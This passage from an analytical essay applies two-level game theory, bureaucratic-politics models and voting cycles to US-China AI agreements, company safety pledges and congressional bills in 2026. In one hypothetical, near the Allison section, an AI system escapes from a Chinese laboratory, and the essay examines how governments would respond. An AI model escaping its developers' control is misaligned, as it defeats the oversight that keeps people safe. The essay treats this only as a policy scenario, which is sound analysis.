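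The government has so far offered developers discussions more than rules. Stanley Woodward, the head of the Antitrust Division, said that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting, and the Justice Department is reportedly considering updated guidance. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), was still asking contributors whether existing law was sufficient or companies needed clearer guidance from the agencies. New guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that companies would have to consider trade secrets, export controls and their duties to shareholders.

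The White House accord largely avoids the problem because it doesn't require anyone to slow down.

### How well companies keep their promises

Companies have a mixed record on earlier voluntary commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises that the White House had obtained from 2023 onward. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over half. Companies did worst at securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. The average score on that promise was 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

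These scores depend on what companies have disclosed. A company that protected its weights well but said nothing about it would get zero, even if it had good reason not to describe its defenses. The study therefore measures only how far the public can confirm that companies have kept their promises.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the plans that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies generally failed to say what level of capability would make them pause development. This is a serious gap because holding back a dangerous model was their most demanding promise in Seoul.

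This study scores companies' documents, which may not reflect their conduct. A company can write a good plan and ignore it, or act carefully despite having a vague one. Mowshowitz similarly worries that companies could game the risk reports that Amodei wants the law to require.

For the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts graded eight developers in six areas, using public information and companies' answers to a survey. Overall, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and DeepSeek received a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent catastrophe from systems that surpass human abilities.

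The grades rest partly on the panel's judgment, and a company that answers the survey can give the panel more information than one that doesn't. The institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it has its own view on how much safety is enough. The grades predate the incidents, delays and promises of 2026.

The outside auditors under the White House accord should be able to see things these researchers could not, such as how well a company protects its weights. But the milestones reported in December include no date for publishing the auditors' findings.

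## How domestic interests shape international agreements

A government that signs an international AI agreement needs enough support at home to carry it out. Its legislature may have to vote on the text, and its developers have to follow the resulting rules. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes this as a two-level game, in which governments bargain both with each other and with groups at home. These domestic groups press for the terms they want and can punish a leader who ignores them.

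A government's win-set is the set of agreements that would gain the domestic approval it needs. Two governments can only conclude an agreement that is in both win-sets. Approval may require a formal vote, such as the two-thirds Senate vote required for a US treaty, or just the cooperation of whoever could block the agreement. The process need not be democratic. For example, Japan's military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty in 1930.

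### Bargaining over strictness

Suppose that AI agreements differ only in strictness, from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete halt). The groups that matter in state A would accept anything from 2 to 6, and those in state B anything from 5 to 9.

| What happens in A | A's win-set | B's win-set | Possible agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 to 6 | 5 to 9 | 5 to 6 |
| A lobby turns key legislators against strict terms | 2 to 4 | 5 to 9 | None |
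| A serious AI incident alarms the public | 2 to 8 | 5 to 9 | 5 to 8 |

Even if both governments wanted an agreement throughout, the lobby would still end their chances of reaching one. The incident improves those chances because legislators compare an agreement with having none, rather than with their ideal one. The more they fear having no agreement, the stricter the terms they will accept.

#### Better terms from a narrow win-set

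A wide win-set makes agreement more likely, but it can also weaken a government's bargaining position. Suppose A's government wants the loosest terms it can get, B's wants the strictest, and they always settle on the middle of the possible range. Before the incident they agree on 5.5, and after it on 6.5, because B knows that A can now accept stricter terms. If A's legislature instead refuses anything above 5.2, they agree on 5.1, which suits A's government better than 5.5.

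The economist Thomas Schelling had already argued, almost thirty years before Putnam, that a negotiator who visibly cannot concede has an advantage. For example, while negotiating the Panama Canal treaty in the 1970s, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept it.

A government can say this even when it isn't true. Suppose A can accept up to 6 but claims that it cannot accept more than 5.2. If A values an agreement by how far it falls below its real limit, it gains 0.5 by being honest, 0.9 if B believes the bluff, and nothing if B walks away. A therefore does better on average by bluffing if there is more than a 56% chance that B will believe it. But if B also bluffs, claiming that it cannot accept less than 5.8, they will fail to agree even though both could have accepted 5.5.

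A government's claims about what its domestic politics will allow are hard for other governments to check. Putnam found that negotiators at a 1978 economic summit in Bonn were usually wrong about politics in the other countries. US President Jimmy Carter had promised to free domestic oil prices, and he sent a senior senator to Bonn to help convince West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, that he could do it by 1981 but not at once. A government negotiating over AI might likewise bring legislators from both parties, who can say directly what they would vote for.

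### Divided governments and informed legislators

Milner and Rosendorff (1996), in *Trade Negotiations, Information and Domestic Politics*, find that divided government makes international cooperation less likely. In their model, when an agreement is reached anyway, it is the legislature that benefits. A president has the best chance of getting the agreement she wants when government is united. This differs from the argument that a narrow win-set improves a government's terms, which implies that a president facing a hostile legislature ought to bargain well abroad. Milner extended the 1996 argument in a 1997 book, *Interests, Institutions, and Information*.

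The strictness scale can help explain the difference. Suppose A's president would most like an agreement at 6, while the legislature would most like 3 and refuses anything above 5.2. The legislature's limit moves the agreement from 5.5 to 5.1, which is better for the legislature but worse for the president. Whether A has gained therefore depends on whose preferences count as A's.

Domestic division can make an international agreement easier to reach. In an example adapted from Putnam, a legislature considers two possible agreements, one based on company audits and the other on monitoring chips. Suppose 45% of legislators want audits and would rather have nothing than monitoring, while another 45% want monitoring and would rather have nothing than audits. The remaining 10% prefer monitoring but would accept either. Each agreement would then beat having none by 55% to 45%, so a negotiator could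 win approval for whichever one the other state accepts. If 90% wanted only audits, the legislature would be more united, but the negotiator would have only one agreement to offer.

Pahre (2001) adds that a divided government also affects what happens if talks fail. Division makes a treaty harder to ratify, but if it also makes that outcome worse, the two sides may become more willing to settle. For example, if Congress could not agree on any domestic AI rules, the country might be so exposed that a treaty looked more attractive.

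#### What an endorsement tells a legislator

Few legislators can judge a technical treaty for themselves. In Milner and Rosendorff's model, cooperation is more likely when domestic lobbies inform the legislature about the treaty before it votes, especially if the treaty would otherwise fail.

Suppose A's legislature accepts a strictness of up to 6 but can't tell whether the thresholds in a draft amount to 5 or 7. It thinks there is a 60% chance of 7. If an agreement at 5 is worth 1 and one at 7 is worth −1, the draft has an expected value of −0.2, and the legislature rejects it. Now suppose an industry group understands the thresholds and also accepts up to 6. It will endorse the draft only if the strictness is 5, so the legislature can follow its advice.

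An endorsement is less useful to legislators if it comes from a group whose interests are very different from theirs. A group that accepts up to 8 would endorse either version, and a group that accepts only up to 4 would oppose both, so legislators would learn nothing from either response. But if the second group did endorse a draft, they could be confident that the terms were mild. Congress would therefore learn more about how burdensome a limit on large training runs is from chip sellers' support than from the support of a campaign for a pause.

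### When a government cannot keep its word

Putnam calls it voluntary defection when a player breaks an agreement because it gains by doing so, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Involuntary defection happens when a government intends to keep its promise but cannot get the necessary approval. In the 1960s, for example, other countries disliked a method the United States used to value certain imports. American negotiators agreed to abolish it during world trade talks, but Congress refused to approve the change.

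The fear of involuntary defection can prevent an agreement between governments that trust each other's intentions. Suppose government B has to act before government A, and gains 2 if A then delivers but loses 3 if A fails. B should sign only if it thinks the chance of failure is below 40%. It might want evidence that A's legislature will approve the agreement, or a larger side payment to cover the risk. B may also pretend to have doubts to get the larger payment. Better monitoring of data centers will not reassure B, because B is not worried about secret cheating.

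A fine can deter a leader who is tempted to cheat, but it won't sway a hostile legislature unless it would hurt the legislators blocking the agreement or the people who elect them. Putnam similarly argues that a modest side payment that wins over undecided legislators helps an agreement more than a large one that benefits people who already support it.

Leaders sometimes keep international commitments even when they could break them, as Carter did after the Bonn summit. West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy by 1% of national income, and Japan to aim for 7% growth, in return for Carter's promise on oil prices. Both countries had carried out their parts more than six months before Carter acted on his. By then he could have kept the benefits and dropped an unpopular measure, but he went ahead. Putnam thinks the summit succeeded because a powerful minority inside each government already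 wanted what foreigners were asking for. Schmidt privately favored the stimulus and let others appear to push him into it.

Foreign pressure might help officials who already want stricter AI rules if they can point to an ally's request. Pressure from a country the public sees as an adversary is more likely to cause a backlash. For example, a Chinese demand that the United States slow AI development could weaken the political position of Americans who agree with it.

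### Who gains and who loses

The same AI agreement would affect domestic groups very differently.

| Group | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | Less fear of being overtaken; existing models sell for longer | Delay, audits, and a lost lead if outsiders continue |
| Smaller developers | Time to catch up if only the leaders slow down | Audit costs that weigh heavily on a small budget |
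| Publishers of open models | Time to match the best closed models | Nothing to sell or share if approval is refused; no way to recall a copied model |
| Chip sellers | Demand for chips that can prove how they were used | Fewer sales for large training runs |
| Security agencies | Limits on a rival's weapons and cyberattacks | Limits on their own, and inspectors near their secrets |
| Workers | More time to adjust to automation | Slower growth in pay; fewer jobs building data centers |
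| The public | Less risk of disaster | Later benefits, for instance in medicine |

An agreement's design determines which domestic groups it affects most. A cap on computing power would hurt chip sellers far more than a duty to report incidents would. Requiring every model to pass an inspection before release would be hardest on publishers of open models, because anyone can download and alter those models afterward, so the publishers can't promise that safeguards will survive.

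The gains from a treaty are mostly spread over many people, while some of the losses fall on a few companies. Suppose a treaty is worth $10 to each of 300 million people and would cost one chip company $1 billion. The public gains three times what the company loses. But the company has good reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars fighting the treaty, while nobody will spend much to gain $10. Putnam notes that the groups most affected by an agreement will usually have special influence over its ratification.

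### DuPont and the Montreal Protocol

Producers sometimes support a treaty that restricts them. In the 1980s, the American company DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and foams. Chemists had warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont opposed strict limits for years, then said in 1986 that it would support an international limit. In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The US Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0.

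DuPont had several reasons to prefer a treaty. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. Substitutes would cost more, so customers had little reason to buy them while CFCs remained cheap and legal. Congress and the Environmental Protection Agency were also considering limits that would have bound American producers but not European ones. This illustrates Pahre's point about failed talks, because DuPont had to compare the treaty with the American rules it might face without one.

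Scholars disagree about how much the prospect of profit mattered. Kenneth Oye and James Maxwell (1994) treated the case as an example of regulation that benefits the companies it regulates. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), disputes the popular story that DuPont already had substitutes ready and wanted a treaty to create a market for them. He argues that most of the work on substitutes came after the treaty. The timing of DuPont's decision gives his account some support. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman still told senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. About three weeks later, after a panel of scientists reported that ozone losses were worse than expected, the company promised to stop making CFCs.

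The threat of one-sided domestic rules may be the most useful part of the case for AI, and it does not depend on how that dispute is settled. A developer facing a strict law in its own country has reason to want the same law for foreign rivals. The comparison is weaker in other respects. DuPont could survive without CFCs, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling advanced models. DuPont could also offer its customers a substitute that cooled refrigerators just as well. A developer that slows down can make its current model more reliable, but it has nothing to sell to a customer who wants a rival's more capable model.

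### The United States in late 2026

President Trump told the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also rejected international regulation of AI. The next day, the heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down and wanted global safety rules, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

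Within a week, however, Trump's government had agreed to the incident channel with China, and Trump had signed the White House accord. The understanding with Xi about military AI followed in November. So Trump has become more willing to make agreements about AI, but he still rejects any that would slow American development. He might accept an agreement at level 1 or 2 on the strictness scale, but not one at level 5.

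A chief negotiator's refusal matters more than an ordinary lobby's because he can veto an agreement that would win approval at home. Putnam's example is the Treaty of Versailles. In 1919, perhaps 80% of the Senate and the public favored ratification with certain reservations, which Britain and France would have accepted. President Woodrow Wilson rejected them, and the treaty failed. If a president did want a treaty to slow AI development, 34 senators could block it. He could avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president could drop it just as easily.

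#### What voters want

Most Americans favor caution on AI, according to polls. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published that October, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for such a ban. Both polls came before the incidents of 2026.

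The polls probably overstate how much pressure a president would feel. Respondents can agree with a statement without giving anything up, and few people may change their vote over AI. The pollsters also did not ask whether Americans should slow down if China did not, the objection any treaty would face in the Senate.

#### The Sanders-Casar bill

On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. Companies would need the department's approval to release an advanced model. Scripps News reports that they would also need a federal charter, and that the bill would ban AI that builds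 new AI without human involvement. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

Some employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it by then. Two bipartisan bills are less restrictive. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, and the FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk.

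The Sanders-Casar bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent it, according to the sponsors' announcement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. If American developers stopped before an agreement was reached, China could benefit from their restraint without giving anything in return. American negotiators would badly need an agreement, because failure would leave only their country bound, and Chinese negotiators would know it. A pause that lapsed unless China matched it within a year would give China more reason to sign.

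Even a bill that fails can affect what companies will accept. A developer that thinks a future Congress might pass a ban has more reason to support audits or a waiting period now, much as DuPont had reason to support a treaty when Congress was considering limits on CFCs. The effect depends on developers taking the threat seriously, and Trump could veto the bill if Congress passed it.

#### The charge of regulatory capture

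Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control over the rules or officials meant to restrain it. David Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of this when he dared them to slow down on their own. In a post of 13 September, quoted at length in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he wrote that the two companies form a duopoly at the frontier and want evaluators to police competitors who have not reached it. He also questioned the independence of the evaluator METR because of its links with Anthropic's investors and staff.

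Sacks would rely on product liability, under which a company pays for the damage its products do. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that strict European rules of this kind were due to start on 9 December 2026. Liability has the advantage that a company cannot use it to keep out a competitor whose products do no harm. But a court can award damages only after the harm has happened, and a developer can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Liability is therefore better suited to ordinary failures than to the catastrophes that an international agreement is supposed to prevent.

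*Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall, makes an economic argument for the charge of regulatory capture. An audit costs about the same regardless of company size, while liability rises with the harm a product does. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company with $10 billion, but 25% of the revenue of one with $20 million. The column argues that Meta has the most to lose from federal approval, because its open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones and rules could preserve that gap. It also cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

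The rules can exempt small companies. Amodei's proposed law, for example, would cover only developers at or near the frontier. A company with $20 million would pay nothing unless it grew enough to train a frontier model, and an audit would then cost little compared with the training. The exemption would not help Meta, which is large enough to be covered and publishes models that an inspector might refuse to approve.

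Sanders and Casar share the suspicion of the companies but want more regulation. Sanders said that "a handful of Big Tech CEOs" must not write their own rules, and his bill would take the decisions away from them. An industry seeking protection from competition would be unlikely to ask for a permanent ban on the product it hopes to sell. But the industry could still capture a new department, which would need experts who understand frontier models. Many of those experts work for the companies or for groups that the companies' investors support.

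The column emphasizes that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who both invested in Anthropic, also fund organizations that campaign for AI safety, and that Moskovitz has spent over $1 billion on the cause. These links are a good reason to require evaluators to disclose their funding and to let a public body choose them, but they do not show that the warnings are false. Someone who sincerely feared AI might have both funded safety groups and invested in the developer that seemed most careful.

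In Milner and Rosendorff's terms, Sacks is saying that Congress learns nothing from an endorsement by Anthropic or OpenAI, because each company would support rules that hurt its rivals whether or not the danger was real. Legislators can partly test this by checking whether a company also supports rules that would cost it more than they would cost its competitors, such as strict liability.

#### Political money

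Companies and investors are funding both sides of the dispute over AI rules. In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict AI rules, especially those of individual US states. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

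These sums show that the groups think legislation matters a great deal, but not that either side can buy the result. They also make it harder to say what "the industry" wants. Brockman later joined OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence. The two positions are compatible if he wants one national rule instead of fifty different ones, but a fund that defeats candidates who favor regulation may also make a national rule harder to pass.

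### What can be known about China

In public, China's leaders support both AI safety and rapid development. Xi told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that AI brought new kinds of risk, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. In his meetings with Trump in 2026, he again spoke of keeping AI under human control. But China agreed to nothing at those meetings that obliges it to slow down, and its industrial plans call for rapid development. A 2017 plan set out to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025, the government set adoption targets for AI agents and devices of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

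China's state media attacked Amodei in September 2026 over his call for tighter export controls. The attack is therefore weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a slowdown that came with access to chips.

Chinese interests are divided too. Developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek would benefit from an agreement that let them buy more American chips, while Huawei, which sells Chinese chips, benefits when they can't buy American ones. Many of China's best models are open-weight, so a rule requiring approval before release would hurt their publishers. Leaders who worry about political control have their own reasons to fear AI that nobody can supervise, and the government already requires companies to register many AI services.

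Outsiders can read speeches, regulations and the published views of scientists, but they cannot observe how the leadership weighs them. In 2025, for example, the national legislature dropped a general AI law from its work plan. Advocates of growth may have defeated advocates of regulation, or officials may have preferred to regulate one problem at a time, as they had already done with recommendation algorithms and generated content. The limited public evidence is consistent with both explanations.

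Putnam's theory suggests that China's political system both helps and hurts it in negotiations. Leaders who don't answer to an independent legislature have a larger "win-set", the range of agreements they could get approved at home, so they can more credibly promise to carry out a deal. But a diplomat from an entrenched dictatorship cannot convincingly claim that domestic opponents rule out a concession. If so, American negotiators could hold out for better terms by pointing to opposition in the Senate, and Chinese negotiators would have no equivalent.

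That advantage may be smaller than it looks. A Chinese official can point to public targets that the leadership would be embarrassed to miss. And because foreigners can't see the debate inside the Chinese government, they may overestimate how much it can concede. American demands based on that overestimate could end the talks, as bluffing by two governments did on the strictness scale.

### Does the theory predict the agreements or only describe them?

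The agreements of late 2026 are easy to explain with win-sets, because neither the incident channel nor the loose promise about military decisions required a Senate vote or a large sacrifice by any domestic group. But the explanation is circular if the only evidence of a government's win-set is which agreements it signed, since any agreement it signed would then count as inside the win-set and any it refused as outside.

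Putnam finds the same fault in earlier work, in which scholars explained foreign policy by how "strong" a state was in relation to its society but judged that strength partly by whether the state got its way. He describes the two-level game as a metaphor that still needs to become a theory. To make predictions with it, an observer would have to estimate the win-sets in advance, from sources such as legislators' votes, lobbying and leaders' statements.

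Trump's speech to the UN allows a rough test because he gave it before both the incident channel and the company accord were agreed. Someone who took him at his word would have correctly predicted that the agreements would not limit the speed of AI development. But the same prediction follows from treating the United States as a unitary actor trying to keep its lead, so it is weak evidence that domestic interests shaped the agreements.

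The theory was less accurate about bargaining power. It predicts that a government with a narrow win-set should get better terms, and the American win-set was narrow because the president refused limits, Congress could hardly pass a law, and a Senate rule favors opponents of treaties. Yet the September texts place almost identical duties on both countries, and China did not adopt the term "super intelligence" in its own version. The texts contain no burdensome commitments, so there may have been too little at stake for either side to gain an advantage.

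Evidence for the prediction about incidents is mixed. Within days of OpenAI disclosing the attack on Hugging Face, the Kill Switch bill was introduced in Congress, and six companies later accepted controls meant partly to prevent such break-ins. The incident seems to have made Americans more willing to accept rules against that particular failure, but it did not make Trump more willing to accept a slowdown. An example in which one incident moves a single limit from 6 to 8 is too simple to show this difference.

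Putnam proposed a test to distinguish his theory from models that treat each country as a single actor. If governments bargain at two levels, they should aim concessions and threats at undecided groups in the other country, even when different ones would matter more to that country as a whole. In AI talks, China might offer to buy goods from the states of wavering American senators, or the United States might ease restrictions on the chips that matter most to Chinese companies willing to accept audits. The agreements reached so far include no clear example of this.

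## Where treating a state or company as one actor fails

Saying that the United States prefers a joint pause to a race treats the country as a unitary actor. It assumes that the country has one ranking of the possible outcomes, which changes only when the facts do, and that whoever makes the choice can carry it out. The race models need both assumptions. If a state's ranking depended on which officials came to a meeting, its rival could not work out a best reply. If a government chose to be careful and its developers went fast anyway, the two countries would end up in a different cell of the table than the government intended.

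The theory of win-sets only partly drops the assumption that a state is one actor. It allows for groups that can block an agreement, but it still assumes a chief negotiator who knows what she wants and speaks for the whole government.

### Allison's three explanations of one crisis

In a 1969 article, *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, and a 1971 book, *Essence of Decision*, the political scientist Graham Allison made the classic case against treating a state as one actor. He explained the October 1962 crisis three times, each time with a different assumption about who was acting.

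- **Rational actor.** A state picks the best means to its goals. The United States chose a blockade of Cuba because it showed resolve without starting a war, and left the next move to the Soviet Union.
- **Organizational process.** A government is a set of large organizations, and each does what its routines have prepared it to do. The Soviet Union shipped its missiles to Cuba in great secrecy, but the crews then built the launch sites in the same layout as at home and without camouflage, so American analysts could recognize them. One planner who wanted secrecy would hardly have done both.
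- **Governmental politics.** Officials with different jobs and views bargain, and the result may be something none of them intended. Many of President Kennedy's advisers first favored an air strike. The blockade won after some of those closest to him argued for it and the Air Force would not promise that a strike would destroy every missile.

The three models lead to different predictions about how a state would respond to an AI incident. Suppose China warns the United States that an AI system has escaped from a Chinese laboratory. Under the first model, the United States chooses the response that serves its interests. Under the second, the office that receives the warning does what it has practiced, so a cyber-defense office will treat the escape as an attack. Under the third, the response depends on which officials take part in the decision that day.

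Critics thought Allison had gone too far. Stephen Krasner argued in 1972 that a president appoints the senior officials and decides whom to listen to, so a president who lets the agencies have their way has chosen to do so. He also worried that blaming the bureaucracy excuses elected leaders. David Welch, reviewing the evidence in 1992, found that officials' jobs poorly predicted the positions they took. The same year, Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond objected that Allison's rational actor was too simple, because a rational state would also consider what its rival expects it to do. They argued that Allison's third model included so many factors that it ruled out almost nothing, and that routines often let an organization do things no individual could.

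These objections apply most strongly to the third model. An observer can afterward find infighting behind almost any decision, so infighting is a useful explanation only if someone can say beforehand who will disagree and who will win. The objections are weaker against the second model, because an outsider can often learn an organization's routines before a crisis.

### A majority with no consistent ranking

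A group can lack a consistent ranking of its options even if each of its members has one. Suppose three equally large factions in a government have to choose among racing, setting up an incident channel while development continues, and pausing.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faction 1 | Race | Channel | Pause |
| Faction 2 | Channel | Pause | Race |
| Faction 3 | Pause | Race | Channel |

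Faction 3 has the most unusual ranking. Its members might believe that a channel would make the race look safe without making it safe, while an open race would soon scare the public into demanding a pause.

Factions 1 and 3 prefer the race to the channel, factions 1 and 2 prefer the channel to the pause, and factions 2 and 3 prefer the pause to the race. Whichever option the government picks, two of its three factions would prefer the same alternative.

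The result then depends on the order of the votes. Suppose officials vote on two of the options and put the winner against the third. If everyone votes honestly, the option left for the second vote always wins. Clever factions will anticipate this. When the pause comes last, for example, faction 1 knows that the race would lose to the pause, so it supports the channel in the first vote, and the channel goes on to win.

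| Option held back until the second vote | Winner if all vote honestly | Winner if all vote tactically |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | Channel |
| Race | Race | Pause |
| Channel | Channel | Race |

Either way, the official who sets the agenda can get any of the three outcomes. If the government adopts a pause in March and then decides to race in June, a foreign government might conclude that it lied in March, even though nobody in it had changed their mind.

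Such cycles are unusual. If each of three voters is equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, the chance of a cycle is only 5.6%. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles disappear when the options lie along a line, such as from lax to strict, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favorite. If faction 3 ranked the channel second, the channel would beat both other options regardless of the order of the votes. So in a debate about AI policy, the risk of a cycle comes from people who prefer both extremes to the compromise.

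### Who would answer an incident alert

A government with a settled view may still lack the power to carry out its choice, which is the second half of the assumption. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written in mid-2026, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both Washington and Beijing. The people who know most about testing AI models have little power, which lies instead with agencies that know little about the models. No single institution in either government combines the five functions the report examines: technical evaluation, national-security review, industrial policy, diplomacy and political authorization.

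The table applies its account to a warning about an AI incident.

| Body | What it could contribute | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | More experience of testing frontier models than any other US agency | Power to order anything; developers work with it voluntarily |
| US National Security Agency | Technical skill, secret intelligence, influence | An easy way to talk to China, since it is a spy agency |
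| US National Cyber Director's office | Coordination of cyber defense | A role in dangers beyond cyberattacks |
| US Treasury | Access to the president; the lead in talks with China | Staff, and a background in AI |
| China's foreign ministry | Contact with other governments | Rank to direct the army, police or regulators |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Control over which AI services may open; a short route to Xi | A focus on frontier risks, since it mainly supervises content, data and algorithms |
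| China AI Safety and Development Association | Links to leading institutes, some of which test models | Official authority; it is a network and tests nothing itself |

Even within a single department, offices can have different powers over AI developers. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, cannot stop a model's release, but another part of the department used export rules to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. CAISI's position has also been insecure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

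An executive order that June began to combine skill and power. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their strongest models before release, and security agencies and CAISI are to test the models for cyber capabilities. But participation is voluntary, and the threshold for concern is secret. American officials using an incident channel might therefore be unable to tell their Chinese counterparts what level of capability had alarmed them.

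Asia Society calls China's system "fragmented by design" because Xi has balanced responsibilities among his senior colleagues instead of putting one of them in charge of AI. Cai Qi, his chief of staff, helps oversee internet regulation, while Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang is responsible for technology and growth. A diplomat who received an American warning would have to get it to one of these men, or to Xi, before anyone could order the security services to hold back.

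These delays matter to the sender too. In the earlier example of an American system that accidentally attacks a Chinese network, a prompt warning saved each side 4 units of expected harm but did 2 units of harm to the United States by revealing a weakness. Suppose the warning has to pass through four offices in Beijing, and each has an 80% chance of understanding it and passing it on in time. All four will do so only 41% of the time, so the warning saves the United States 1.6 units on average, less than the 2 it loses by revealing the weakness. The United States would do better to keep quiet, even though both governments wanted the channel.

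A duty officer on each side with a direct line to the leader's staff would fix much of this at little cost. The September agreement named no one for the job. Asia Society's account predates that agreement, and both governments may have filled some of the gaps since, but it explains why they might have found it easier to announce a channel than to staff one.

### Elections and state laws

A new administration can rank outcomes differently from the old one. The change of president after the 2024 Geneva talks ended both the dialogue and the State Department post whose holder had helped lead it. Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing, since diplomats and White House aides had run the talks and no technical agency had a stake in continuing them. By contrast, the promise Biden and Xi made that year about nuclear launch needed no staff to maintain it.

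Long agreements have to survive several such changes. Under a plan by the AI Futures Project, which Gan uses as a test case, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. The deal would have to outlast the American elections of 2032 and 2036. If each election had a 25% chance of producing a president who dropped the deal, it would have a 56% chance of surviving both, however well inspectors could monitor data centers.

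The United States also divides power between Washington and the states. California requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to its Office of Emergency Services. New York has passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027. Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A Chinese official who took Trump's speeches as the American position would underestimate the rules American developers already face.

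US state laws cannot replace an international agreement, because the Constitution forbids states to make treaties, but they can affect one. A California state office might hear of an accident before the federal officials who have promised to tell the Chinese government about it, and the September agreement does not require California to inform those officials.

Companies have reason to want one federal law instead. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been quietly showing around. The bill would have stopped states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports, and undone most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. The Commerce Secretary would have had to persuade a federal court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that nothing milder would work in order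 to halt a dangerous training run. The order to halt would have lapsed after 45 days.

Wiblin campaigns for more pressure on AI companies, and a leaked draft may not be a company's final position. Still, the draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's essay of 30 November, in which he said that states should remain free to pass stricter laws. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or its lobbyists and chief executive may have wanted different things, and outsiders have no good way to tell which.

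### Inside a frontier developer

A company looks more like a single actor than a government does, because it has a chief executive and can dismiss people who disobey. But at least four groups can change what it does.

| Group | What it can do | Why its ranking may differ from the others' |
|---|---|---|
| Executives | Decide what to train and release | Their standing depends on keeping up with rivals |
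| Board | Dismiss the chief executive | It may have a duty to a public mission as well as to profit |
| Investors | Supply money, sell shares, sue | They want a return, and some also own part of a rival |
| Staff | Object, leak or leave | They see the systems first, and can find work elsewhere |

Not all investors push for speed. Microsoft and Nvidia have backed both OpenAI and Anthropic. An investor with equal stakes in two rivals loses little if one overtakes the other, but loses on both if there is a disaster. In the 2016 race model, such an investor would have enmity close to zero, which favors safety.

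#### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do this, but more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

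The board could make the decision but not carry it out, because a company without its researchers would have been worth little. Besides loyalty to Altman, many of the staff had a financial motive, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion.

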